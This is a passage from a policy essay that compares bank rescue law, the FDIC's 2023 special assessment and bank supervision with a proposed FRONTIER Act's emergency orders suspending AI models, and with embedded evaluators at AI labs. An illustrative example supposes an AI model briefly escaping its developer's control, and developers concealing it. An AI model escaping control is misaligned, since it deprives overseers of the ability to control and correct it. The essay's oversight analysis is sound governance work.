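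In his reply essay on legal triggers, Menon argues that judges work slowly, look backward and lack current information, while a delay of one or two days can let a panic spread. He also worries that an agency that fears losing in court might choose a weaker measure with a firmer legal basis, or wait until it is too late. He cites research on rules that agencies issued during the pandemic, many of which courts struck down. Over time, agencies became less likely to replace the rules they lost.

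Saffarini's theory depends on officials having something to lose in court. The AIG case offers little support for it, since the Fed's decision stood, the shareholders received nothing and an appeals court vacated the finding of illegality. MetLife's victory is better evidence, although the council had other reasons not to designate anyone afterwards. If the ruling did discourage the council, it may have discouraged sound designations as well as weak ones, which is Menon's concern.

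Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that law matters much in either direction. Their *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that Congress and the courts arrive too late and know too little, so they hand power to the executive branch and rarely take it back. They think politics and public opinion restrain officials more than judges do. Menon cites one of their examples, the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks. Congress put an expiry date in the law but made most of the provisions permanent when the date came.

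The history of wartime cases gives them some support. Legal History Blog's *Tyler on Judicial Review during Emergencies* (2023) presents work by law professor Amanda Tyler, who finds that the Supreme Court has regularly given the government wide discretion in national emergencies, as with President Lincoln's blockade in the Civil War and the mass detention of Japanese Americans in the Second World War.

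But law can shape what officials do even when no judge is involved. In 2008, the Fed could not buy Bear Stearns's assets, so it lent money to a company that would. The FDIC has not repeated its industry-wide debt guarantee since Congress began requiring its own vote on such guarantees. These limits changed the form of the response and probably how fast officials could act, which is more than one would expect from Posner and Vermeule's account.

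Menon's objection about speed is strongest for a bank rescue, which officials must complete in a weekend and cannot easily reverse. It is weaker for an order that keeps an AI model switched off for months, because a court that takes three weeks to rule can still end the order early. The more specific triggers he wants would also make review by judges more useful.

### Court review under the FRONTIER Act

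Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, no court could review, pause or cancel a provisional emergency order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Until then, the developer could only ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.

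The bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than "more likely than not."

After a final order, the developer could sue only in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, and both that court and the appeals court would have to move as fast as possible, though neither would have a deadline for ruling. The order would stay in force unless the court paused it, which it could do only after finding the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A developer could therefore lose at both stages without anyone outside the Commerce Department deciding that the danger was probably real.

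A developer that ignored the order could not later defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid. This rule has a precedent from the Second World War, when the government set maximum prices for many goods and a special Emergency Court of Appeals heard challenges to them. Legal History Blog's *Baylin Duryea on Judicial Review of Wartime Price Control* (2025) describes that court as having kept the price controls under legal oversight. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of sellers who had broken the price rules and had not first challenged them in the special court.

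The table compares the bill with two procedures already in the U.S. Code, the liquidation power and the procedure for temporary orders against government-backed housing finance companies such as Fannie Mae.

| Order | When a company can first get to court | If the judge has not ruled |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly liquidation | Before the takeover | The takeover goes ahead after 24 hours |
| Temporary order, housing finance | Within 10 days of receiving it | The order stays in force |
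| Provisional order, FRONTIER Act | Only after a final order | The order stays in force for up to 45 days |
| Final order, FRONTIER Act | As soon as the Secretary issues it | The order stays in force for 90 days, and longer if renewed |

Under the rule in the third row, a developer would apparently have no way to challenge a provisional order that lapsed without the Secretary issuing a final one. If a model earned $20 million a day, a 45-day shutdown would cost the developer $900 million in revenue, and the Secretary could avoid defending the order in court by letting it lapse.

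The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims, but it seems to cover only claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It might not cover a developer that accepted that the law was constitutional but argued that a particular order punished it for criticizing the President. The government would probably argue that such a claim falls outside the exception, though a court might read the exception more broadly to avoid a constitutional problem.

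Early court review is risky because a judge who did not understand the evidence could let a dangerous model back online, and a lawsuit could reveal a weakness that attackers might use. But the housing finance procedure lets a company go to court within days while the order stays in force, and the liquidation procedure lets a court hear a case in secret. Congress could combine the two by allowing a sealed challenge to a provisional order within 10 days, limited to whether the Secretary had any reasonable evidence of an imminent danger. The order would stay in effect unless the judge found none.

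Nobody could use any of these procedures to challenge a failure to act. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and the bill provides for review only of orders. People harmed by a model the Secretary had not restricted probably could not get a court to review that failure.

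## Moral hazard, and charging the industry for the cost

The main economic objection to rescues is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when they expect someone else to bear the loss. Judges seldom hear this objection. In 2023 the protected depositors paid nothing for their rescue. The law makes other banks pay through a special assessment, which covers the cost but does less to discourage risk.

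### How an expected rescue makes risk cheap

Suppose a company keeps $10 million in a bank, far above the insurance limit. It thinks the bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in the next year, and that uninsured depositors would then lose 20 percent of their money. Its expected loss is 1 percent of 20 percent, or 0.2 percent a year, which is 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). To make up for that, the company will want about $20,000 a year more in interest than a perfectly safe bank would pay.

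Now suppose the company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the government would protect every depositor. It would lose money only in the remaining 10 percent of cases, so 2 basis points, or $2,000 a year, are enough.

A bank has more reason to take risks when its depositors expect a rescue. Imagine a bank with $1 billion of uninsured deposits that can choose between a cautious strategy, with a 0.1 percent chance of failure, and a risky one, with a 1 percent chance. The risky strategy earns an extra $1 million a year. If depositors expect no rescue, they charge 2 basis points for the cautious strategy and 20 for the risky one. The difference of 18 basis points costs the bank $1.8 million a year, which is more than the extra earnings. If depositors think a rescue is 90 percent likely, the difference shrinks to 1.8 basis points, or $180,000. The bank then gains $820,000 a year by taking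 the risk, while the FDIC's insurance fund bears most of the potential loss.

Few depositors do this arithmetic. They are more likely to discipline a bank by moving their money, but an expected rescue also gives them less reason to do that. The 20 percent loss is also high, since uninsured depositors in 2023 would apparently have lost around 10 percent. A 10 percent loss would halve all the interest figures above.

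The argument also assumes that depositors were watching their banks. According to GAO, uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were 70 to 80 percent of its assets between 2018 and 2022, compared with a median of 31 to 41 percent at similar banks. The bank roughly tripled in size from 2019 to 2021. Its customers either expected a rescue or were not paying much attention. If they were not paying attention, there was less depositor discipline for the 2023 decision to remove.

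### What depositors did afterward

GAO has examined moral hazard twice. In 2010, it concluded that using the systemic risk exception "may weaken" incentives to manage risk if people come to expect similar help. It added that an announcement could have this effect even if the Treasury Secretary never signed a determination. Its evidence included academic studies, one credit rating agency's research and interviews with three economists, a banking association and a banking analyst. It advised Congress to require stricter supervision of the largest firms, because creditors had probably become less careful about them.

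For its 2025 review, GAO read 18 studies and interviewed four academics, including the economist Alan Blinder. The studies and interviews generally supported the view that protecting all deposits can calm a panic but also encourages banks to take risks and depositors to stop monitoring their banks. The studies were published between 2013 and 2023, so they could show little about how people behaved after March 2023. GAO did not estimate the size of the effect.

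The 2023 deposit figures only modestly support the theory. The FDIC's rule on recovering the cost, *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (Federal Register, 2023), reports that outflows of uninsured deposits slowed significantly at certain banks after the announcement, as one would expect if depositors believed the government would now protect them. But uninsured deposits fell by about 8 percent across the industry in the first quarter of 2023, and especially sharply at banks with $50 billion to $250 billion of assets. That quarter includes the run itself and the ten weeks before it, so the decline is better evidence of fear than of lasting habits.

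Some regional and mid-sized banks later told the FDIC that the uninsured deposits they had reported for 2022 had since left or become insured. Customers who were sure of a rescue would have had little reason to move their money or arrange insurance. First Republic Bank failed on May 1, seven weeks after the government had protected all depositors at two other banks. JPMorgan Chase took over all of First Republic's deposits, so uninsured customers lost nothing, even though officials did not use the exception.

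The eight American banks that regulators consider globally important did somewhat better, losing an average of 2.1 percent of their uninsured deposits in the quarter. This fits the view that depositors expect the government to protect the biggest banks first, a belief that the Congressional Research Service warns could put small banks at a disadvantage. But the results varied widely, from two banks that gained deposits to one that lost nearly 17 percent.

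Bondholders appear to have stayed cautious, since insuring regional banks' debt remained expensive for the rest of 2023. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rescue did not cover the failed banks' bondholders or shareholders, so other banks' bondholders still had a reason to watch for risk.

A better test would compare the interest that risky and safe banks pay on uninsured deposits, before and after the rescue. If the gap shrank, depositors had probably become less careful. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the Fed was raising interest rates at the time and regulators were examining banks more closely. For now, it is reasonable to believe that the rescue increased moral hazard, but there is little sign in the early figures that depositors treated all their money as safe.

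### The bill for 2023

The FDIC decides how to divide a special assessment among banks after considering who benefited, the state of the economy and the effects on the industry. The 2023 special assessment was the first under the systemic-risk exception, because fees had more than covered the FDIC's losses on the 2008 guarantees.

The FDIC first decided how much of the loss came from the rescue. It estimated in November 2023 that the two failures would cost $18.7 billion. Because 88 percent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured, it attributed 88 percent of that bank's $17.8 billion loss, or $15.7 billion, to protecting uninsured depositors. At Signature, it attributed 67 percent of the $0.9 billion loss, or $0.6 billion. The total was $16.3 billion. The insurance fund would have paid the other $2.4 billion anyway, so the special assessment did not cover it.

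The charge is based on a banking organization's uninsured deposits on December 31, 2022, minus $5 billion. The original rate was 3.36 basis points a quarter, or about 13.4 a year, for eight quarters. At that rate, a bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits would pay about $26.8 million a year on $20 billion.

The $5 billion deduction exempts most small banks and prevents a sudden jump in cost at the threshold. If the rule had instead charged banks above $5 billion on all their uninsured deposits, a bank with $5.1 billion would have paid about $6.8 million a year and a bank with $4.9 billion would have paid nothing. With the deduction, the first bank pays on only $100 million, or about $134,000 a year. A company that owns several banks gets one deduction to share among them.

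The FDIC received 312 letters about its proposal, most of them supportive. Many of the objections came from banks that wanted to pay less:

- One letter argued that the largest banks had not benefited from the rescue and had been a source of strength. The FDIC replied that larger banks had generally gained the most from the stability that followed.
- Thirteen letters asked for a later date, so that banks would not pay for deposits that had since left. The FDIC kept December 2022 because it best showed which banks had been vulnerable to a run.
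- Twenty-five letters asked for special treatment of deposits backed by collateral. The FDIC answered that collateral may lose value in a crisis and can increase the insurance fund's losses when a bank fails.
- Three custody banks, which hold assets for investors, said the formula treated their business unfairly. The FDIC noted that they held large uninsured deposits whatever they did with the money.

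As another letter observed, the total was fixed, so any discount for one bank would have raised the cost for others.

The total itself has moved as the FDIC has sold the failed banks' assets.

| Date of estimate | Cost of protecting uninsured depositors |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | $15.8 billion |
| November 2023 | $16.3 billion |
| March 2024 | $19.2 billion |
| September 2025 | $16.7 billion |

The FDIC's March 2024 estimate might have required it to charge banks for longer than eight quarters. The estimate then fell, and the original rate would have collected about $250 million too much. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) therefore cut the rate for the last quarter from 3.36 to 2.97 basis points, with payment due on March 30, 2026. Hill's *Interim Final Rule to Amend Special Assessment Collection* (2025) described the aim as recovering the loss "without overpaying or underpaying".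 The sample bank would have paid about $53 million over the eight quarters.

The assessment originally covered 114 banking organizations. Mergers had cut the number to 110 by September 2025, when the FDIC insured 4,388 institutions. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 update still gives 110 banks and $16.7 billion.

The final amount is not yet settled. The $16.7 billion includes $1.71 billion for the disputed deposit of Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company. A federal judge in California rejected the former parent's claim on August 28, 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). If the ruling becomes final and the other estimates hold, the FDIC will have collected more than it needs and must credit the excess against the banks' regular insurance premiums. The sample bank's share would be about $5.4 million. When the FDIC finishes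 winding up the two failed banks, it will either give a further credit or send a final bill with 45 days' notice.

### Why the survivors pay

The special assessment keeps the cost away from taxpayers, but the surviving banks paid it because the two failed banks no longer existed. The failed banks' shareholders lost their money when the banks closed, and would have lost it even without an assessment.

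The charge also does little to correct the incentive described above. A bank cannot reduce its bill by becoming safer, because the bill depends on the uninsured deposits it held in 2022. Two banks with the same uninsured deposits pay the same amount even if one is much riskier. One letter proposed adjusting each bank's rate for its capital and its exposure to interest rates, but the FDIC preferred the simpler formula.

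Banks might still hold fewer uninsured deposits if they expect another assessment. The 2023 charge came to about 26.5 basis points in total. As a rough estimate, a charge that size every 15 years, about the time between the 2008 crisis and the 2023 failures, would cost less than 2 basis points a year. In the earlier example, the expected rescue saved the risky bank 18 basis points a year. The assessment would offset about a tenth of that saving, and the cautious bank would pay just as much.

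The alternative is to charge in advance. The Congressional Research Service notes that if all deposits had been insured from the start, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature would have paid premiums on them before they failed. The two banks had about $231 billion of uninsured deposits in 2022. At the 2023 rate, they would have paid about $310 million a year, so they would have needed 54 years to cover the $16.7 billion. Other banks would therefore still cover most of such a loss. But charging in advance would raise a bank's bill as it took on more deposits above the current insurance limit, while its managers still had time to respond.

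Charging in advance also avoids collecting money from banks when they are weak. The FDIC spread the 2023 charge over two years partly for this reason. The Times Leader editorial *Americans rely on deposit insurance. Now is the time to fortify it* argues that the fund should be large enough to handle failures without charging banks more in a crisis, when they can least afford it. But in June 2026 the FDIC proposed lower regular premiums because the fund was healthy, according to *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026). The editorial says large banks would get a second cut if they gave the FDIC access to their critical data and systems.

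Courts can place some of the cost closer to those responsible. Stempel reports that the judge in the $1.71 billion case held the parent company responsible for the bank officers' negligent risk-taking because it had chosen to run the bank through them. The ruling hurts the parent's creditors, but Wall Street investors had bought the company's debt at a discount, according to American Banker's *FDIC won’t have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*. Many who lent to the parent before the collapse had therefore probably already sold at a loss, and the investors who bought the debt had no part in the bank's mistakes.

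The FDIC is also suing 17 of the bank's former officers and directors, including its chief executive, Gregory Becker, for billions of dollars, accusing them of gross negligence. The defendants probably can't repay that much, but the risk of losing their own money may influence other bankers more than a charge on the industry would. In 2023 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have let the FDIC recover pay from executives responsible for certain failures. Some academics told GAO that recovering pay would be difficult, partly because employment contracts are hard to break.

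Regulators have also tried to make a rescue look less certain. In August 2024, the FDIC and the Fed told certain large banking companies that their plans for an orderly failure should not assume the government would use the systemic risk exception. This may help a little, but depositors are likely to put more weight on what the government did in 2023.

### When bad news is expensive to report

A systemic-risk determination benefits the depositors of a failed bank, whereas an emergency order suspending an AI model would deprive its developer of income. A developer would therefore have little reason to take extra risks in the hope of an order, and the greater danger is that it would hide bad news to avoid one.

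Banks face a version of this problem. The run on Silicon Valley Bank began after the bank announced its losses. But a bank can tell its examiners about a weakness in private, and examiners often find weaknesses themselves. Officials know much less about what happens inside an AI company.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer finds that an AI model briefly escaped its control, and nobody outside the company knows. If the developer reports the escape, the government suspends the model for 45 days, and the developer loses $900 million in revenue. If it keeps quiet, officials may still find out, perhaps from an employee or a customer, and would then impose the same suspension plus a penalty.

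If a suspension costs C, the chance of discovery is d and the penalty is P, then reporting costs C and staying silent costs d × (C + P) on average. A developer that cares only about money therefore reports when P is greater than C × (1 − d)/d. If the suspension costs $900 million and the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the penalty must exceed $900 million × 0.7/0.3, or $2.1 billion. The last column assumes that the government halves the cost of suspension for developers that report.

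| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if reporting costs $900 million | Penalty needed if reporting costs $450 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 30% | $2.1 billion | $600 million |
| 60% | $600 million | None |
| 90% | $100 million | None |

Better detection sharply reduces the penalty needed to deter concealment, and so does milder treatment of companies that report. Large fines are a weak substitute for either. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for violating an order is $10 million a day. Even if the same rate applied to concealment, a developer would have to hide the incident for 210 days before the fine reached $2.1 billion.

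Under the FRONTIER Act, a report would not always lead to a full suspension. If only one report in four did, reporting would cost the developer $225 million on average. Staying silent, with a 30 percent chance of discovery, would cost $270 million on average even without a penalty, so the developer would report. But if officials shut down the first company to come forward, others might decide not to report.

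The model leaves out several things that make companies more likely to be honest. An uncontrolled AI system could do more damage if the company hides it, and the company might have to pay for that damage. Many employees would also refuse to cover up a serious danger, and any one of them could reveal it by telling an official.

It also leaves out two ways to avoid reporting that a penalty for concealment might not cover. A developer could quietly fix the problem, which would remove the immediate danger but leave officials unaware that other companies' models might have the same fault. It could also run fewer tests and so find fewer problems, and it is hard to punish a company for failing to report what it never learned. Duties to test and report before an emergency are therefore needed alongside the penalty.

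The government could instead compensate a developer that reports promptly. If it paid half of the lost revenue, the developer's choice would look like the last column of the table. But the developer would then bear only half the cost of having built a dangerous model and have less reason to prevent the danger. Compensation meant to reduce concealment would therefore bring back ordinary moral hazard. A smaller payment, perhaps limited to the costs of investigating and repairing the fault, would be a more sensible compromise.

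### When an AI company expects help

Ordinary moral hazard would also return if investors thought the government would save a large AI company from bankruptcy. Suppose lenders think a developer has a 5 percent chance of defaulting each year, and that they would lose 60 percent of their money if it did. They will want 3 percent a year for the risk, or $300 million on a $10 billion loan. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that the government would repay them in full after a default, they will accept $150 million. The developer saves $150 million a year without becoming any safer, and can borrow more to grow faster.

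*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the think tank New Consensus, argues that AI companies have borrowed heavily, that banks are exposed to the loans, and that hospitals, power grids and government agencies increasingly rely on a few providers. It predicts that officials will repeat the rescues of 2008 and 2023 if the AI boom ends badly.

The prediction is plausible but rests mostly on the banking precedents. A rescue like those of 2023, which covered only depositors, would do little to reassure investors in an AI company. A bankrupt developer's customers might also be able to switch to a rival within days. The case for a rescue is stronger for a company whose service nobody else could replace quickly.

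A developer could also come to depend on officials' reluctance to act. If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on a model, a Secretary of Commerce may hesitate to suspend it even when the danger is real. A developer that knows this has less to fear from an order, and has a reason to get its model into as many essential services as possible. The government can weaken this incentive by requiring hospitals and banks to keep a backup they can switch to, which makes the threat of suspension credible.

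### What an AI levy could pay for

The bank assessment recovers money the FDIC spends to protect depositors. Ordering a company to stop running a model costs the government very little, so an AI levy would have to fund something else, such as specialists who test models, help for customers who lose an essential service, or repairs after an attack. It could also pay to keep a bankrupt developer's service running, which is closer to what the FDIC does.

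New Consensus wants a levy for this last purpose. A council of regulators would name the technology companies whose failure would do the most damage, and a new agency modeled on the FDIC would take over any that became insolvent. The agency would turn them into public utilities or research institutes instead of selling them. Shareholders would lose everything, and executives would have to return bonuses from the previous five years. The named companies would pay premiums into a "Digital Stability Fund". Companies with more debt, more dangerous models or worse safety records would pay higher rates. A tax on advanced chips and large training runs would help pay for the new agency and its public computing services.

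Charging in advance is a real improvement on the bank assessment, because a company that later fails will at least have contributed. The proposal has weaknesses, though:

- It applies when a company runs out of money, so it would do nothing about a dangerous model at a profitable developer.
- The government would take over the failing company's senior debt. Senior lenders would then expect repayment and have less reason to worry about risk, much like the depositors in the first example.
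- The new agency could forbid a failing company to delete its models, to stop valuable technology from being lost. In an emergency, officials might need a dangerous model deleted.
- New Consensus describes the computing tax as progressive but does not suggest a rate. Its estimate for a separate charge on the largest banks also looks wrong. It expects 0.05 percent of their deposits to raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year, which would require $30 trillion to $40 trillion of deposits, far more than all American banks hold.

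The basis for a charge matters as much as its rate. The FDIC used uninsured deposits because the banks that held the most of them had gained most from the rescue. AI has no obvious equivalent. A suspended developer's rivals might gain by taking its customers, but they could also suffer if the public lost trust in all AI products.

| What the levy charges | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
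| Training operations above a threshold | Easy to define, and the FRONTIER Act already uses 10^26 operations | Misses dangerous models that cost less to train |
| Advanced chips | Few sellers, so easy to collect | Also charges harmless uses, such as weather forecasting |
| Revenue from AI products | Companies already keep audited accounts | Misses models that a developer uses only internally |
| Safety record | Risky companies pay more | Gives companies another reason to hide incidents |

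The last row is a problem for New Consensus. If one reported incident raised a company's premium by $50 million a year, the company would count that increase as a cost of reporting. Outside testers' results would be a safer basis for premiums, because the developer has less control over them.

A charge on training could copy the FDIC's deduction. Suppose the levy were $1 million for every 10^25 operations above 10^26. A developer that used 5 × 10^26 operations would pay $40 million, and one that used 1.1 × 10^26 would pay $1 million. Without the deduction, the second developer would pay $11 million and would have a strong reason to stop just short of the threshold.

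Charging the AI industry after a disaster would be harder than charging banks. A $16.7 billion bill averages about $150 million each when divided among 110 banks, but would average about $2.8 billion each among six large AI developers. The company that caused the damage might also be bankrupt. The developers would have a stronger reason to warn officials about a careless rival, but also to exaggerate a rival's faults.

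A small annual fee seems easier to justify. A team of 100 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, which is what the larger developer in the example would pay for a single training run. A fee of that size would do little to discourage risk, but it would fund people who could find problems a developer has not reported, and the table on concealment suggests that this is worth more than a larger fine.

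## Supervision before the emergency

Bank supervisors employ people to look for problems that a company has not reported. Supporters of this practice often argue that officials can make an emergency determination in a weekend only if they already have the facts.

Officials can act in a financial emergency without having supervised the company or gathered all the key facts beforehand. In September 2008 the Fed agreed within days to lend to AIG, which it did not supervise. In March 2023 nobody could have held the most important facts in advance, because customers were still withdrawing their money. But officials had the right to demand answers from banks over a weekend, and staff who knew the banks well enough to understand the answers. Without those, they would have had to rely on public information and whatever the companies chose to tell them.

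### What bank supervisors have

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each large bank it supervises. According to the Fed, the team meets managers regularly, reads internal risk reports and examines particular subjects in depth. Supervisors also run the same examination at several large banks, which makes a weak bank easier to spot. Banks with less than $100 billion of assets get a single point of contact and lighter monitoring.

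Supervisors summarize what they learn about a bank in ratings, which are confidential because publishing a bad score could start a run. The main system, CAMELS, is named for its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each part and the bank as a whole receive a score from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). When supervisors find a specific fault, they send the bank a written finding called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention".

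Every bank also reports its balance sheet each quarter, and the largest must submit plans showing how the government could wind them down.

The 1991 law that created the least-cost rule also requires supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls, whether or not they feel ready. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and supervisors must restrict its growth. When its tangible equity is 2 percent of its assets or less, supervisors normally have 90 days to close it. For example, if a bank with $110 million of assets and $10 million of equity writes off $8 million of loans, it has $102 million of assets and $2 million of equity left. That ratio is just under 2 percent, so the 90-day period begins.

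### Thirty-one open findings

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank closed. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's executives and directors but also wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

Fed supervisors knew of problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. They had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. Twelve of the 31 required immediate attention. Other banks under the Fed had around 10 open findings, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

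| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank 2 overall and 1, the best score, for liquidity |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, but put off a lower rating for the parent company's governance |
| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Cut the bank's overall and management ratings to 3 and its liquidity rating to 2 |
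| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modeled interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Warned senior Fed staff about withdrawals and losses on securities |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

All six liquidity findings stayed open for the 16 months until the bank ran out of cash. Even after the August 2022 downgrade, supervisors rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory.

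The December memo reported that clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, 12.5 percent of their total balances. It warned that the bank would take large losses if it had to sell securities to cover further withdrawals. The bank announced such a sale 14 weeks later.

The Fed's review gives several reasons for the slow response. The team that took over in 2021 considered a "Deficient-1" governance rating that autumn but held back because its predecessors had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. When supervisors finally gave that rating in August 2022, they told the company that its weaknesses put its soundness at significant risk, in a letter later released by the Federal Reserve (2023). The rating created a presumption that supervisors would seek an informal agreement on fixing the weaknesses, but nearly seven months later the agencies were still exchanging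 drafts. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* also concludes that concerns in one of the supervisors' own letters could have led them to consider a lower management rating.

Supervisors told the reviewers that policymakers had pushed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, describes the review's most interesting conclusions as also its most nebulous. No formal policy required supervisors to change their approach, so the evidence of the change comes mainly from interviews and the record of what staff did.

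The effect of the size thresholds is easier to document. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its stricter supervision program from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that program for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. When the bank crossed the threshold in 2021, the Fed had to build a new team while the bank was already in trouble. The San Francisco Fed asked for 20 people in all but had 15 at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's risks while it was still in the lighter program.

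American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases than on the 2018 changes. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners already had considerable powers but looked at the wrong risks, acting more like management consultants. The open findings give this some support, since 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But the six liquidity findings addressed the right risk, and supervisors still did not get the bank to fix the problems in time.

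The required corrective action did not help either, because it depends on a bank's capital level. The rules let the bank leave unrealized losses on its securities out of its regulatory capital, and supervisors still rated its capital satisfactory. Supervisors therefore had to decide for themselves when to take tougher action on the problem that caused the bank to fail.

### Did supervision help over the weekend?

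The Federal Reserve's (2023) review ended at March 8, so it did not cover the weekend of the determinations. GAO's account suggests that supervision helped officials decide quickly, mainly by giving them information about banks other than the one that had failed.

According to GAO, supervisors had figures on withdrawals and cash, and also learned that some banks were replacing lost deposits with more expensive wholesale funding, which the FDIC expected to reduce lending. Treasury staff had only public filings and secondhand reports. If every agency had been limited to those sources, officials could still have acted by Sunday, but they would have known much less about whether the run was spreading.

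This is reasonable evidence that supervision improved the decision and sped it up, though nobody can say by how many hours or days. It is poor evidence that supervision prevents emergencies, because the FDIC had repeatedly found weaknesses in Signature Bank's liquidity planning since 2018 and the bank still failed on the same weekend.

Inspectors at AI companies could prevent trouble and improve officials' decisions in an emergency, but each benefit needs its own argument. Inspectors might be worth having for the better decisions alone, even if they rarely stop a company from getting into trouble.

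### What officials can see inside AI companies

No federal agency keeps resident examiners at AI developers. The closest thing to a supervisor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small part of the Commerce Department that tests models that companies choose to share. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the center's predecessor access to new models, and it tested one from each company before release that year.

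Congress has never formally authorized the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would authorize it, along with $100 million a year for three years.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government see their most capable models before release. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a developer can submit a model for evaluation, and officials use a classified benchmark to judge its hacking ability. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government up to 30 days of access before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

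Taking part is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order rules out using it to create a licensing or approval system. But TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that companies seeking federal contracts may feel obliged to join.

The administration had finished the detailed framework by early August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. The clearest public sign that anyone has used the process is a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had submitted its Astra model.

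The order lets officials see only one kind of danger at one moment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a nearly finished model could not have caught incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model it is running. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but the argument is sound. A bank examiner who saw only the products a bank was about to launch would miss most of what can go wrong.

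States get some information after something has gone wrong. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a related one. These reports go to state officials, who cannot issue a national order, and developers may have reason not to file them.

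### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies and several others signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave inside access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms. The six have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's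 findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also at an early stage.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 and presents them as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

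| Arrangement | Done by the end of November 2026 | Unsettled or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Framework finished; OpenAI says it submitted Astra | The standards and the results |
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR's team at work; SecureBio reviewing one chapter | How much access the others will get |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Four agreements signed | Whether access will match an employee's |
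| White House accord | Anthropic and OpenAI have named evaluators | What the other companies will do |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is scale. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Silicon Valley Bank, far from the country's largest bank, had 15 dedicated examiners, fewer than its supervisors had asked for.

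Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had good access, but they were short of staff, and their findings did not change the bank's behavior quickly enough.

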